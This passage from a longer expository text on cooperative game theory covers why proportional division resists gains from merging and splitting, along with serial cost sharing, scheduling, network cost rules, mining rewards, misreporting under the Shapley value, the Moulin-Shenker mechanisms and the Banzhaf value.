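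### Why only proportional division resists both

The proportional rule is the only one that passes every test in these examples, and there is a proof that no other rule could. It concerns the division of a fixed amount E among claimants whose claims add up to T, on these assumptions:

- The rule covers every group of claimants drawn from a pool of at least three possible names, and every way of distributing T among them.
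- The awards add up to E.
- No award is negative.
- Neither merging two claims into one nor splitting one claim into two ever raises the combined award, so both leave it unchanged.

Then a claim of x must receive xE/T.

Let P, Q and R be three possible claimants. Suppose P claims x and Q claims the rest, T − x. If Q splits its claim with R, together they receive what Q received before, so P's award does not change. It also does not change if they then merge under R's name. Any larger group of rivals can be merged into one in the same way, so P's award depends only on its own claim, given E and T. It doesn't depend on P's name either. Suppose R claims T − x and the only other claimant, either P or Q, claims x. R's award is the same in both cases and the other claimant gets the rest of E, so P and Q receive the same amount for the same claim. Call that amount f(x).

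Now let P claim x, Q claim y and R claim the rest. P and Q receive f(x) + f(y) separately and f(x + y) if they merge. Since merging leaves their total unchanged,

$$f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y).$$

The award f(x) is therefore additive in the claim x. A claim of zero receives nothing and a claim of T receives E. If T is divided into t equal parts, each part must receive E/t, so a claim made up of s parts receives sE/t. This determines the award for every claim that is a rational fraction of T. The remaining claims require non-negativity. Because f(y) is never negative, f(x + y) is never less than f(x), so a larger claim never receives less. If x/T is irrational, f(x) therefore lies between the awards for the rational fractions of T below and above x. As those fractions approach x/T, their awards approach xE/T, so f(x) = xE/T.

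At least three names are necessary. With only two, the pair always receives E whether or not it merges, so the condition rules nothing out. The awards must also be limited in some way, because some additive functions are unbounded on every interval.

O'Neill proved the first version under more assumptions, including that the rule treats equal claims equally, is continuous at some point, and does not change anyone's award when claimants with zero claims are added. Youngsub Chun showed in 1988 that the condition on zero claims was unnecessary, and de Frutos replaced equal treatment and continuity with the requirement that awards be non-negative. Ju and colleagues weakened this to require only that some claimant's award be bounded above or below over some range of claims. They also showed that it is enough to rule out manipulations by pairs, which are the easiest to arrange.

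If claimants can transfer claims but not change their number, more rules are immune to manipulation. Ju and colleagues found that, given the same mild bound, these are the rules that give each claimant an amount independent of its own claim plus an amount proportional to it. Equal division per head is one of them, although a claimant who could add names would exploit it. The result also applies to taxes. When a government redistributes income among a fixed group of at least three people, the only schemes that nobody can exploit by shifting income to someone else are flat taxes with lump-sum transfers, provided that all income is paid out, nobody ends with a negative amount and nobody gains by giving income away. In *Coalitional Manipulation on Communication Network*, Ju let only people with some line of communication collude, and found that the set of immune rules can grow or shrink with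 the pattern of connections.

Proportional division allows priorities as long as they attach to claims rather than claimants. Suppose a firm has 90 left, owes 60 to bondholders and has shareholders with claims of 100. It can pay the bonds in full and 30 per cent of the shareholders' claims. Someone with 30 in bonds and 50 in shares receives 45 in total, whether they hold these claims under one name or several.

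### Costs that depend on use

The theorem extends to a shared service whose total cost depends only on total use. Merging users does not change the total cost, and the proportional rule charges every unit the average cost. If a service costs the square of the number of units, two users who want 1 and 2 units pay 9 in total, and average-cost pricing charges them 3 and 6.

Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker proposed a rival method, serial cost sharing, in 1992. The smallest user pays an equal share of what the service would cost if everyone wanted as little as it does. The remaining users pay that amount too, then split equally the extra cost of serving each of them up to the next smallest demand, and so on. With the same demands, the small user pays half the cost of 2 units, which is 2, and the large one pays 7. If the large user enters as two users of 1 unit each, all three pay 3, and its bill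 falls from 7 to 6. If instead the service has a fixed cost of 6 and each unit costs 1, the small user pays 4 and the large one 5. Splitting would then raise the large user's bill to 6, so two small users would gain by merging.

Serial sharing does, however, protect a small user from increases in a larger user's demand. If the large user in the first example raises its demand from 2 units to 3, the total cost rises from 9 to 16. Under average-cost pricing, the small user's bill goes from 3 to 4 although its use has not changed. Under serial sharing, it stays at 2, and the large user pays for all of its own extra use. Average-cost pricing protects the group against false names but lets each member pass on part of the cost of its own demand.

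Landings, debts and units of use add up when their owners merge, but runway needs do not, because a merged airline needs only the longest of its members' runways. Suppose the airport divided the runway's cost of 18 in proportion to the cost of the runway that each airline needs. Airlines with needs of 6, 12 and 18 would pay 3, 6 and 9. If the first two merged, they would report a need of 12 instead of 18 between them and pay 7.2 instead of 9.

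### Queues

Waiting time is not additive either, so users can gain by splitting or merging their jobs. Suppose a server handles one job at a time and takes the shortest first, which minimises total waiting when everyone's time is equally valuable. One user has a job of length 1 and another has a job of length 3, so the first finishes at time 1 and the second at time 4. If the second user instead submits four jobs of length 0.75, they all go first, and the second user finishes at time 3 and the first at time 4. If the server takes the longest job first, users can gain by merging. Two users with jobs of length 1 each would wait behind a job of length 1.5, but if they combine their jobs into one of length 2, it goes first.

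Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, proved that every fixed rule for ordering jobs is open to splitting, merging or both. A lottery can avoid this if users care only about their expected wait. His proportional rule randomly draws the job that goes last, with probabilities proportional to length, and repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. With jobs of length 1 and 3, the long job goes last with probability 3/4, so its user expects to finish at 3.75. If that user splits the job in any way, the other user's job still goes last with probability 1/4, so the expected finish is still 3.75.

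Under the lottery, the two users' expected waits add up to 5.5, compared with 5 when the shortest job goes first. Splitting can also hurt another user without helping the one who splits. If the long job is split into jobs of 1 and 2, the short job's expected wait rises from 1.75 to about 2.17.

The server could instead keep the efficient order and use money to correct the incentives. Moulin (2004), in *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting and Transferring of Jobs*, showed that no cash transfers can prevent both merging and splitting when the server can see the length of a job but not who owns it. The total to divide now depends on how the work is grouped. Jobs of 1 and 3 have finishing times that add up to 5, but the same work reported as four jobs of 1 has finishing times that add up to 10. Transfers can stop pairs of users from shifting work between them, and essentially only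 a one-parameter family of methods does so. One method in the family is merge-proof and another is split-proof. Split-proofness, unlike merge-proofness, conflicts with several simple tests of equity, so a designer who can stop only one manipulation gives up less equity by stopping merging.

These results are for a single server. Banerjee and Trudeau (2026), in *Queueing and Scheduling Problems with Multiple Servers*, found that much of the mathematics of one-server games fails with several servers unless users can divide jobs into pieces as small as they like. They knew of no earlier game-theoretic work on scheduling jobs of different lengths across several servers.

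### Networks

Houses can connect to a water source directly or through one another, and the cheapest network that reaches all of them is a minimum cost spanning tree. Some houses can merge by building links among themselves in advance and then appearing to the planner as one house. They save money if their new joint share plus the cost of their own links is less than the sum of their old shares.

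Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2010), in *Merge-proofness in minimum cost spanning tree problems*, use an example with three houses to show that no rule that treats identical positions alike can always prevent houses from gaining by merging. Connecting any house directly to the source costs 28. Linking house 1 to either of the others costs 16, and linking houses 2 and 3 costs 8, so the cheapest network costs 28 + 16 + 8 = 52. If houses 2 and 3 merge, two identical houses remain in a network that costs 44, and each pays 22. Adding 8 for their own link, the merged pair pays 30 in total, so a merge-proof rule may charge houses 2 and 3 at most 30 when they stay separate. If house 1 merges with either of the others, the remaining network costs 36, or 18 each, and the link between the merging houses costs 16, so each of these pairs may pay at most 34. The three limits add up to 98 and count every house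 twice, so the houses together can pay at most 49, which is less than the 52 the network costs. Özsoy had shown in 2006 that dropping the equal treatment of identical houses does not help.

The example depends on ties between costs. A rule proposed by Charles Bird in 1976 is merge-proof whenever no two links that could belong to a cheapest network have the same positive cost. Under this rule, the planner builds the network outwards from the source, always adding the cheapest link to a house not yet in it, and each house pays for the link that brings it in. A group that merges would pay for the link that brings in its first member, plus the group's own internal links. Replacing the members' original links with these still connects everyone, so the new network cannot be cheaper than the original. The group therefore saves nothing by merging.

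Other rules fail even without ties. In a second example, linking houses 1, 2 and 3 to the source costs 90, 72 and 84 respectively, while linking 1 to 2 costs 18, 1 to 3 costs 12, and 2 to 3 costs 24. Under the Shapley value the houses pay 37, 28 and 37. If houses 2 and 3 merge, they pay 33 plus 24 for the link between them, a total of 57 instead of 65. That link is not part of the cheapest network, so the merger raises the total cost by 6. House 1 pays 51 instead of 37, which covers both the extra cost and the pair's gain of 8. The nucleolus, a rule that makes the worst-treated coalition as well off as possible, also rewards this merger, as do two more recent rules that Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga tested.

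Bird's rule gives up a good deal of fairness. In this example, house 2 pays 72 for the link that carries everyone's water, while houses 1 and 3 pay 18 and 12. A planner with better information might avoid this trade-off. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A monotonic and merge-proof rule in minimum cost spanning tree situations*, showed that merge-proof rules exist if the planner can tell which houses have merged. Under a stronger version of merge-proofness and some further conditions, only one rule remains, a weighted version of the Shapley value.

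### Rewards for mining

In a system like Bitcoin, a participant can open any number of accounts, so nobody can tell who has merged or split. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the record by guessing solutions to a puzzle, and the winner receives a fixed reward. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of all guesses, so its expected reward is proportional to its computing power.

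Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked whether another rule for paying miners would work as well as the proportional one. The puzzle does not require the proportional rule, since a system could collect many solutions to an easier puzzle, use them to estimate each miner's computing power, and then pay by almost any formula.

If miners are paid in proportion to the square of their computing power, they can gain by merging but not by splitting. With miners of power 1, 1 and 2, the two small ones each receive 1/6 of the reward, but if they merged they would receive 1/2 together. Paying in proportion to the square root has the opposite effect. If one of two miners with power 4 splits into four accounts of power 1, its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

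Chen and colleagues proved that the proportional rule is the only one that pays out exactly the whole reward, treats miners alike, never charges them, and prevents manipulation by merging or splitting. Unlike de Frutos, they assume equal treatment, but they require less protection against merging. They require only that at least one miner does not gain when miners merge and share the proceeds by computing power. If the system may withhold part of the reward, the proportional rule can also pay out a fraction that rises with total computing power.

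This analysis assumes that miners care only about their average reward, but a small miner might wait twenty years for its first block. If two miners each have a 1 per cent chance of winning and agree to share, each has a 2 per cent chance of half the reward. The average is the same and the risk is lower, so cautious miners prefer to merge. Chen and colleagues proved that when miners are risk-averse, no lottery that treats them alike and ever pays a reward can prevent both merging and splitting. This helps to explain why miners form pools. Dividing every block's reward among all miners in proportion to their power would remove this reason to pool, because the system would already share rewards as a pool does.

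### What proportional division leaves out

Proportional division resists false names because it depends only on the size of each claim. In the voting game [51; 50, 49, 1], if a fund is divided in proportion to votes, B and C together receive half of it whether or not they merge, so they lose the gain from merging that they had under the power indices. But the quota has no effect on the shares, so B receives 49 per cent and C receives 1 per cent, although the two have equal power.

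The rule also needs a common unit. In the workshop with an owner and two workers, the profit comes from combining the owner's premises with the workers' labour, and no quantity measures both. Any exchange rate between premises and hours would determine the division before the rule was applied.

Another objection to proportional division is based on need. If a firm has 50 left and its creditors claim 50 and 950, proportional division pays them 2.50 and 47.50. De Frutos cites Aumann and Maschler's argument for equal division, that any part of a claim above the 50 available is arguably irrelevant. An organisation that accepts this argument and pays each creditor 25 needs another way to stop the larger creditor from splitting its claim.

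Finally, the theorem assumes that the claims are true. In the example with 90 to divide, the smaller creditor would raise its award from 30 to 45 by inflating its claim from 50 to 100. A court can check a claim against the contract, but a planner who asks people what a service is worth to them has no document to check.

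## False reports of costs and valuations, 1985 to 2009

Suppose two users each value a shared facility at 1, the facility costs 1 to build, and a planner divides the reported surplus between them by the Shapley value. Each user pays its reported value minus its share of the surplus. One user alone produces no surplus, because its value equals the cost, and both together produce 2 − 1 = 1, so each gets a share of 1/2 and pays 1/2. If one user reports a value of 0.2, the reported surplus falls to 0.2 and each share to 0.1. That user then pays 0.1 and the honest user pays 0.9. The facility is still worth 1 to the user who lied, so its net gain rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

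Understating is profitable here because every 0.1 that a user takes off its report lowers its bill by 0.05, as long as the two reports still cover the cost. It is also risky, because if both users report 0.2, the planner values the facility at 0.4 and doesn't build it, and each user loses the 0.5 it would have gained if both had reported honestly.

### When everyone misreports

In *The manipulability of the Shapley-value*, the economist William Thomson (1988) studied this problem for groups that divide a bundle of goods. He assumed that a planner calculates the Shapley value from the utility functions people report and allocates the goods accordingly. He first considered one cheat among honest people and found that the cheat gets an allocation he prefers, by his true preferences, to the one he would get by being honest.

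If everyone cheats, the reports form a game. The natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Thomson (1979) had already argued in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games* that economists should study these equilibria, because rules that nobody can manipulate exist only for narrow kinds of problems. If every available rule can be manipulated, it is still useful to know how far each one can stray from its intended result.

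For the Shapley value, Thomson found that people's equilibrium reports make the original distribution of the goods appear efficient, hiding all the gains from trade. He also compared the outcomes with those of a competitive market, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand. If nobody may demand more of a good than exists, every competitive allocation for people's true preferences is an equilibrium of the Shapley game. With slight changes to the definition of the value, there are no other equilibria.

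Suppose the owner of a painting would part with it for 20 and a buyer would pay up to 80. The Shapley value splits the reported gain equally, so the price is halfway between the two reports, and honest reports give a price of 50. If only the buyer lies and reports 20, the price is 20 and the buyer takes the whole gain of 60. If both lie, one equilibrium is for both to report 35, because the sale would fall through if the seller asked for more or the buyer offered less. The sale then appears to produce no gain, since the two reports are equal. Any other price from 20 to 80 can also be an equilibrium, and all of these are competitive prices, since the owner would be willing to sell and the buyer would be willing to buy. There are also equilibria without a sale, such as when the owner asks for 80 and the buyer offers 20.

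In these outcomes, the formula still divides the reported gain equally, but the reported gain is zero, and how the two split the real gain depends on the price they happen to settle on.

Thomson (1984), in *The Manipulability of Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, found that a large class of rules, when manipulated, all lead to essentially the same outcomes as a competitive market. These are the monotonic rules, under which a chosen outcome stays chosen if preferences change without any alternative overtaking it in anyone's ranking. Under most of the other rules that interest economists, the starting position appears efficient in equilibrium, as it does under the Shapley value. The competitive market can also be manipulated. Leonid Hurwicz had shown that, with two people and two goods, its equilibria under manipulation include every trade in which neither person trades more than they honestly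 would at the price the trade implies.

### Cost figures inside a firm

The cost of a service can also be manipulated. Suppose a firm makes 100 units each of products A and B, and each unit costs 10. Head office charges both products the average cost, which is also 10. The manager of A then cuts A's unit cost to 8, while B's rises to 16. The average becomes 12, so A's charge goes up even though A is now cheaper to produce. Average-cost pricing prevents users from gaining by using false names, as the theorem on proportional division implies, but it gives this manager little reason to cut costs.

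Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, looked for methods without this fault. He required that if the marginal cost of a product falls at every level of output, its unit charge must not rise. He showed that only one method satisfies this condition and is also symmetric, which broadly means that it treats products with the same effect on costs alike. This is the Aumann–Shapley price, an extension of the Shapley value to goods that a firm can produce in any quantity. If a firm produces quantities x₁, ..., xₙ at a total cost of C(x), the price of good i is

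$$p_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(t x_1,\dots,t x_n)\,dt .$$

The formula averages the marginal cost of good i over a hypothetical expansion of all the firm's outputs, in fixed proportions, from zero to their actual levels. This average corresponds to the average over orders of arrival in the Shapley value, and the resulting charges exactly cover the total cost. In the example above, A pays 8 per unit and B pays 16. If two products interact, the formula divides the cost of the interaction between them. Suppose that x units of one good and y units of another cost 10x + 2xy, and the firm makes 3 units of the first and 5 of the second, for a total cost of 60. The first good's price is 10 + 5 = 15 per unit and the second's is 3, so the charges are 45 and 15, each including half of the joint term of 30.

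Young's theorem does not need the additivity axiom that most earlier derivations of these prices assumed. According to *Cost sharing* (2001), Billera and colleagues had already used the method to set telephone rates in 1978.

The condition concerns real changes in cost and works only if head office can observe them. If head office relies on the managers' figures instead, the manager of A can report a cost of 8 when the true cost is 10. A's charge will then fall just as it would after a real improvement, and the firm will recover less than it spends.

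### Truthfulness, cost recovery and welfare

A planner who cannot observe what a service is worth to people wants them to report honestly, wants their payments to cover the cost exactly, and wants to serve the group for which total value exceeds cost by the most. These aims conflict even in very simple problems. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont proved in the 1970s that no mechanism can always achieve all three, as did Roberts (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009, *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*).

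Suppose again that a facility costs 1 however many people use it, and that users A and B value it at a and b, both less than 1. Users without service pay nothing. The best outcome is to serve both users if a + b is more than 1 and neither if it is less. If B reports b, the planner must therefore serve A whenever A reports more than 1 − b. A's price cannot depend on A's own report, because A would then choose whichever successful report was cheapest. The price must also be exactly 1 − b. If it were higher, A could value the service at just above 1 − b but less than the price, and would do better to report less and go without. If it were lower, A could value the service at just below 1 − b but more than the price, and would exaggerate to get it.

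By the same argument, B must pay 1 − a. The two payments add up to 2 − a − b, which is less than 1 whenever the facility is worth building. If each user values the facility at 0.9, each pays 0.1 and the planner has to find the remaining 0.8 elsewhere.

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, showed that essentially only one mechanism gives users no reason to lie and produces the best outcome, if the planner never pays users and never charges them more than the service is worth to them. This mechanism, which they call the marginal contribution mechanism, leaves each user a net gain equal to the amount that the group's total surplus would lose without that user. The planner then collects less than the service costs, just as paying the owner and workers on the same principle in the first section's workshop would have taken 400 out of a profit of 200.

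The mechanism is strategyproof, but groups can exploit it. In the example above, each user's price is 1 minus the other's report, so if both report 1, both use the facility for free. Even without collusion, a user whom the planner would serve anyway can raise its report and lower someone else's bill at no cost to itself.

Users who would not otherwise get the service can also gain this way. In one of Moulin and Shenker's examples, the service costs 3 for one user, 5 for two and 6 for three, and the users value it at 4, 1.2 and 1.2. With honest reports, the planner serves only the user with the highest value, who pays 3. If the other two both report 4, the planner serves all three and charges them 1 each. Every user is better off, and the planner loses 3.

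The mechanism can also make a cheaper technology look like a bad investment. Suppose all three users in this example really value the service at 4. Each pays 1, so the planner collects 3 towards a cost of 6. If a new technology serves the third user at no extra cost, the total cost falls to 5 and each user's marginal cost falls to zero. The planner then collects nothing, and the deficit grows from 3 to 5.

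A planner facing a narrower problem can sometimes achieve all three aims. Schmeidler and Tauman (1994), in *Incentive-Compatible Cost-Allocation Schemes*, considered neighbouring public utilities, some short of capacity and others with capacity to spare. Those that are short buy together in the cheapest way, and each privately knows the quantity it needs. For a large class of these problems, Schmeidler and Tauman found ways to divide the total cost so that buyers report their true demands, willingly take part and buy efficiently. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies to planners who must deal with every possible combination of valuations.

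### The Shapley value mechanism

A planner who insists on covering the cost exactly must give up the best outcome. Moulin and Shenker's solution charges each person served their Shapley value share of the cost, which doesn't depend on anyone's valuation, and uses the reports only to decide whom to serve.

1. The planner asks each user what the service is worth to them.
2. The planner calculates each user's Shapley share of the cost of serving everyone.
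3. Users who reported less than their share drop out and pay nothing.
4. The planner recalculates the shares for those who remain and repeats the third step.
5. When every remaining user has reported at least their share, the planner serves them at that price.

The three airlines in the airport game need runways costing 6, 12 and 18 and have Shapley shares of 2, 5 and 11. If the runway is worth 2.5, 4 and 20 to them, the second airline refuses to pay 5. The others' shares then rise to 3 and 15, so the first airline refuses too, and the third pays the full 18.

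The method depends on the cost function being submodular, which means that adding a user to a large group never costs more than adding the same user to a smaller group within it. Runways and broadcast networks have this property because a new user can share what others already need. A user's Shapley share is the average cost of adding that user when users join in random order. If one more user is included, each existing user joins either the same group as before or that group plus the extra user, and joining the larger group costs no more. A user's share therefore never rises when the group grows, a property called cross-monotonicity. In the procedure above the group only shrinks, so the share offered to a user never falls.

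This is enough to make truthful reporting the best strategy for a single user. A user's report affects their own price only by determining when they drop out. A user who exaggerates to stay in when the price is above their true value will face the same price or a higher one later. Understating their value can only lose them a service they would have been glad to buy at the final price.

Lying in groups doesn't help either. Suppose the planner would serve a set S if everyone were honest, but serves a set T after some users lie. If T includes anyone outside S, consider the first round of the honest procedure in which a member of T drops out, and call this user K. Every member of T was still present in that round, so K's offer was no higher than K's share in T. K refused it, so K's share in T is more than the service is worth to K. The planner never charges users more than they report, so K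 must have lied and is worse off as a result. If no liar is to lose, T must therefore lie within S. Everyone in T then pays at least as much as before, and nobody gains.

The argument works for any cross-monotonic way of sharing the cost. A planner who wants to favour senior users can, for instance, rank everyone in a fixed order and charge each user the extra cost of adding them to those ranked before them. Moulin also proved that any group-strategyproof and budget-balanced mechanism leaves users with the same net gains as a mechanism based on cross-monotonic cost sharing, provided that it never pays users, never makes them worse off and serves anyone who reports a high enough value.

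If extra users make the service more expensive for everyone, as on a congested network, the Shapley version no longer prevents false reports. Suppose that serving one user costs 1, serving two costs 4, and two users each value the service at 1.5. If both report truthfully, both refuse to pay 2 and neither is served. But a user who falsely reports 2 stays in after the first round and pays only 1, because the other has left. Moulin found that, with costs like these, essentially only the fixed orders are immune to group manipulation, so the planner has to treat identical users differently.

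The proof also assumes a fixed list of users, so users can still lower their joint bill by merging, as the first two airlines could in the airport game.

### The welfare that the mechanism loses

Suppose a facility costs 1 and three users value it at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The planner offers it at 1/3 each, and the third user refuses. The others then face a price of 1/2, which the second user refuses, and the first user will not pay 1 alone. The planner does not build the facility, although it is worth 1.6 to the group, so the loss is 0.6. Among the airlines, the planner excluded two users who would have cost nothing extra, since the third airline needed the whole runway anyway. Serving all three would have been worth 26.5 − 18 = 8.5, but the mechanism achieved only 20 − 18 = 2.

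Moulin and Shenker calculated the largest loss that any valuations can cause. For n users and a submodular cost function C, it is

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subseteq N}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,C(S)\;-\;C(N).$$

For a facility that costs 1, the largest possible loss with n users is 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. In the worst case, the users have values just below 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each narrowly refuses an offer. The sum grows without limit, but slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of n. For the runway, the largest possible loss is 8, and the valuations above cause a loss of 6.5.

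They also proved that every other cross-monotonic method has a larger worst case. One can find the bad valuations for a method by adding users one at a time in some order and setting each user's value just below the share they would pay on arrival. The group then ends up with nothing, and its loss is the sum of these shares minus the total cost. Averaged over all orders, this sum is the same for every method. Under the Shapley value, the sum is also the same in every order, so its worst case equals the average, and any other method must exceed that average in some order. Suppose two users share a facility costing 1 and the planner always charges the whole cost to the senior one. If the senior user arrives first, the shares on arrival are 1 and 0. In the other order they are 1 and 1. The sums average 1.5 and the larger is 2, whereas the Shapley value gives 1 + 1/2 in both orders.

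The table compares the Shapley value mechanism with two others for a facility that costs 1. Under a fixed order, the highest-ranked remaining user pays everything. The marginal contribution mechanism always serves the right users but needs outside money.

| Number of users | Largest welfare loss, Shapley value | Largest welfare loss, fixed order | Largest deficit, marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
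| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 9 | 1 |

For any submodular cost with two or three users, the Shapley mechanism's largest welfare loss never exceeds the other mechanism's largest deficit. With more users, either can be larger. A unit of lost welfare is not equivalent to a unit of deficit, however, and a group with no outside funder can't use a mechanism that runs one. Moulin and Shenker prefer the budget-balanced mechanisms because they resist collusion and let the planner choose the cost-sharing formula. Their paper appeared in a journal as *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (2001).

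To allow comparisons between different kinds of problems, Roughgarden and Sundararajan measured the welfare a mechanism loses relative to the cost of the best outcome. The fraction of the possible welfare that a mechanism achieves would not have worked, because Feigenbaum and colleagues had shown that, even in simple problems, every strategyproof mechanism that roughly balances its budget sometimes achieves nothing when a positive gain is available. Roughgarden and Sundararajan proved that, for submodular costs, the Shapley mechanism never loses more than 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k times the cost of the best outcome, where k is the number of users in that outcome.

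This guarantees a fraction of the welfare when the service is worth much more than it costs. With three users in the best outcome, the loss is at most 0.83 times the cost. If together they value the service at 2.67 times its cost or more, the possible gain is at least 1.67 times the cost, so the mechanism achieves at least half of it. At 1.6 times the cost, as in the example, there is no such guarantee.

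The loss depends on how steeply the cost per user falls as the group grows. If the total cost grows as the square root of the number of users, the loss is at most about equal to the cost, however many users there are. Networks are harder because, when the planner builds the cheapest network connecting users to a source through any intermediate points, the cost is not generally submodular, and the Shapley shares may fall when someone leaves. Kamal Jain and Vijay Vazirani had designed another cross-monotonic method for this problem, which collects at least the cost and at most twice that. Roughgarden and Sundararajan showed that this method's loss is at most proportional to the square of the logarithm of k, and that no mechanism of the same offer-and-refuse type improves on this by more than a constant factor unless it overcharges without limit.

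Outside money can reduce the loss. If a sponsor pays 0.1 towards the facility in the example, the first offer falls to 0.3, all three users accept, and the group gains the whole 0.6. A general subsidy is less effective, because low prices also attract users who value the service at less than it costs to serve them. Roughgarden and Sundararajan measured the loss by the social cost, the money spent plus the value that excluded users miss. With n users, the social cost under the Shapley mechanism can be about log n times the lowest possible. The best subsidy reduces this factor to about the square root of log n, and larger deficits don't reduce it further.

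These bounds apply to mechanisms that make rising offers, so other strategyproof mechanisms might have done better. Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?*, largely ruled this out for a facility with a fixed cost. The Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss of all deterministic, strategyproof and budget-balanced mechanisms that treat identical users alike. Allowing lotteries, approximate budget balance and different treatment of identical users can reduce the worst-case loss by at most a constant factor.

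## The search for a value that merging and splitting cannot change, 1988 to 2026

The Shapley value mechanism can still let players gain by merging. Proportional division prevents this, but it requires claims that add together when players merge, and most coalitional games have no such claims. Game theorists have therefore looked for a rule that can divide the worth of any coalitional game without giving players a reason to merge or split. The raw Banzhaf index comes closest, because two players who merge receive the same total as they did separately. However, its payments may not add up to the amount available. Any rule whose payments always add up to that amount will sometimes give two players a reason to merge, or one player a reason to split.

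### Why the terms cancel

Outside voting games, the raw Banzhaf index becomes the raw Banzhaf value, a player's average marginal contribution to all coalitions of the others. Suppose players i and j merge into one player p, who brings the resources of both to every coalition. For any coalition S that contains neither of them, the two players had four marginal contributions before the merger:

- i joins S and adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).
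- j joins S and i, and adds v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}).
- j joins S and adds v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S).
- i joins S and j, and adds v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}).

In the first two lines v(S ∪ {i}) cancels, and in the last two v(S ∪ {j}) cancels. Each pair of lines leaves v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), which is what p adds to S after the merger, so the four lines add up to twice p's contribution. But the game now has one player fewer, so the value averages over half as many coalitions and the factor of two disappears:

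$$\beta_i(v)+\beta_j(v)=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}2\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S)\bigr]=\beta_p(v_p)$$

where β is the raw Banzhaf value and v_p is the game after the merger.

The terms cancel only because all four contributions have the same weight. With three players, the Shapley value gives more weight to joining nobody than to joining one particular player, so part of v({i}) remains. For the terms to cancel in every game, a semivalue must give every coalition the same weight regardless of its size, and only the raw Banzhaf value does.

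Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) characterized the rule using the effect of mergers. In one version, the raw Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies additivity, equal treatment of symmetric players, a dummy condition and the requirement that a merger of two players never lower their total. The dummy condition is slightly broader than Shapley's and gives a player who adds the same amount to every coalition that amount. Nowak's *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom* (1997) replaced additivity with Young's requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, but then had to require that a merger leave the total unchanged. Lehrer's weaker condition would also have allowed a rule that gives each player its smallest marginal contribution to any coalition.

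Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, explained why an additive rule must be exactly neutral to mergers of two players if such mergers never lower the pair's total. Under an additive rule, reversing the sign of every worth in a game reverses every player's share, so a merger that raised a pair's total in one game would lower it in the reversed game. Casajus also found that Nowak's theorem, and most of Casajus's own earlier ones, included unnecessary conditions, because the dummy condition and exact neutrality to mergers of two are enough to determine the Banzhaf value.

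A simplified case shows how the merging and dummy conditions can together determine each player's payoff. Suppose a venture worth 1 has three indispensable partners, A, B and C, who receive a, b and c. If C merges into A, then A receives a + c in a venture with only A and B. If C merges into B instead, B receives b + c in the same venture. The two partners receive 1 between them, because if they also merged, the dummy condition would give the single remaining player the whole worth. Therefore a + b + 2c = 1. Repeating the argument with B and then A as the partner who merges gives a + 2b + c = 1 and 2a + b + c = 1. The only solution is 1/4 each, so the rule treats the partners equally, although neither condition explicitly requires equal treatment. The payments total only 3/4 of the venture's worth.

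### Agreements short of a merger

Players can also collude while each remains in the game. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studied proxy agreements, in which one player acts for both, and association agreements, in which either player can bring in the other's resources. Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, contrast association with an agreement that Marcin Malawski analysed in 2002, in which neither player takes part without the other.

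In the venture with three indispensable partners, these agreements between B and C have very different effects under the Shapley value but no effect under the raw Banzhaf value.

| Agreement between B and C | Coalitions worth 1 afterwards | Pair's Shapley total | Pair's raw Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B acts for both | A and B, with or without C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
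| Either can bring in the other | A with B, C or both | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Neither takes part alone | A, B and C | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last column follows from the four marginal contributions. Under each agreement, two of the four equal the pair's joint contribution and the other two are zero. The agreements differ only in who makes the joint contribution. Under one it is always B, under another it is whichever player arrives first, and under the third it is whichever arrives second. The Shapley value weights these cases differently, so the pair's total depends on the agreement.

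Haller found that a proxy agreement can lower a pair's joint Shapley value in weighted voting games. When each member has one vote, a proxy agreement lowers the total only in extreme cases such as unanimity, but an association agreement lowers it if the quota is high enough. Casajus (2014) showed in *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value* that, for a fixed list of players, the dummy condition and neutrality to any one of these forms of collusion are enough to single out the raw Banzhaf value.

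### Unbalanced payments and third names

An organisation that paid its members by the raw Banzhaf value would need an outside party to absorb the difference between the payments and the total to be shared. A venture worth 1 with ten indispensable partners would pay each of them 1/512, so together they would receive about 2 per cent of its worth. In the voting game [2; 1, 1, 1], each member is pivotal for two of the four coalitions of the others, so the payments add up to 1.5 when the total is only 1. Scaling the payments to fit the total would turn the raw value into the normalised Banzhaf index, under which the pair again gains from merging.

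The neutrality also holds only for pairs. Suppose one member holds all three votes in a body with a quota of 2, so its index is 1. If it splits into three members with one vote each, the game becomes [2; 1, 1, 1] and their indices total 1.5. Splitting in two steps shows the source of the gain. The first split, into identities with two votes and one vote, gives them indices of 1 and 0, so the total is still 1. When the two-vote identity then splits, its halves have an index of 1/2 each, which leaves their total unchanged, but the other identity's index rises from 0 to 1/2.

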